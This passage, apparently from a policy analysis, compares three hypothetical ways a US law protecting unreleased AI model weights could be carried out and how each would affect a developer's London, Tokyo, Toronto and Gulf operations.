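- a Canadian subsidiary in Toronto that builds tools for customers and tests new models before launch;
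- rented space in a Gulf data center owned by a state-linked company, where the developer serves customers and hopes to start training.

Congress then passes a law protecting unreleased weights and training methods without classifying them. Released models remain commercial products. The table gives a plausible version of each of three ways to carry out the law, none of which is current policy.

| Site | All sensitive work in the United States | Secured research site in London | Joint program run by governments |
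|---|---|---|---|
| London research team | Studies released and open-weight models. Loses the next model and its training code | Approved researchers use the next model from a secured floor, with the weights on US servers | Approved researchers work on the program's models. Governments control staffing and publication |
| Tokyo sales office | Sells released models | Sells released models | Sells what the program releases, perhaps later than now |
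| Canadian subsidiary | Builds tools for released models. Testing moves to California | Same, unless Toronto gets its own secured site | Can test new models if Canada joins |
| Gulf data center | Serves only older models whose theft officials will risk. No training | Same | Same, even if the host helps pay for the program |

Bringing all sensitive work back to the United States is the simplest arrangement to enforce. It would also do the most harm in London, where all 60 researchers would lose the work they were hired for. If half of them agreed to move, the developer would need 30 visas and would lose 30 people who knew its methods. At $103,265 per visa, the fees would total about $3.1 million, which is small compared with the value of the team. Delays, refusals and resignations would matter more. If the law also excluded foreign nationals inside the United States, even the 30 who moved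 would be unable to do the sensitive work.

The secured London site would save more of the research, but how much would depend on the vetting. If officials accepted screening for ties to hostile countries, perhaps most of the 60 could stay on the project. If they insisted on British security clearances, researchers who had recently arrived in Britain might wait years. Britain would probably have to set some of the rules itself so that the developer could defend them under discrimination law. The developer would also pay for guards, an isolated network and inspections, and researchers would have to work more slowly and lock up their phones.

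Canada is as close an ally as Britain for many purposes, but under that arrangement a secured floor for a few testers in Toronto might cost more than it is worth. The developer would probably move those jobs to California or London, and a regime meant to favor allies would concentrate work in one of them, Britain.

A joint program would give allied governments a share in the decisions, and possibly in the costs. It might also suit researchers who could not work for a purely American project. In return, the developer would have to accept that governments could delay a launch, restrict publication or insist on including a rival company. A program built around one model might also be slow to change direction. Members would still need a firm promise of continued access, because Congress could cut them off, as it cut Britain out of joint nuclear work in 1946.

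Operations in Tokyo would change little under any of the three arrangements, and all three would rule out training at the Gulf site. The choice mainly affects London, where the secured site looks best if the lab is important and the two governments are willing to trust each other's vetting. But building and approving it could take years, while the US government could order all sensitive work home in an evening without asking an ally. A developer that waits for a crisis before securing its London lab will probably find that only the first arrangement is available.
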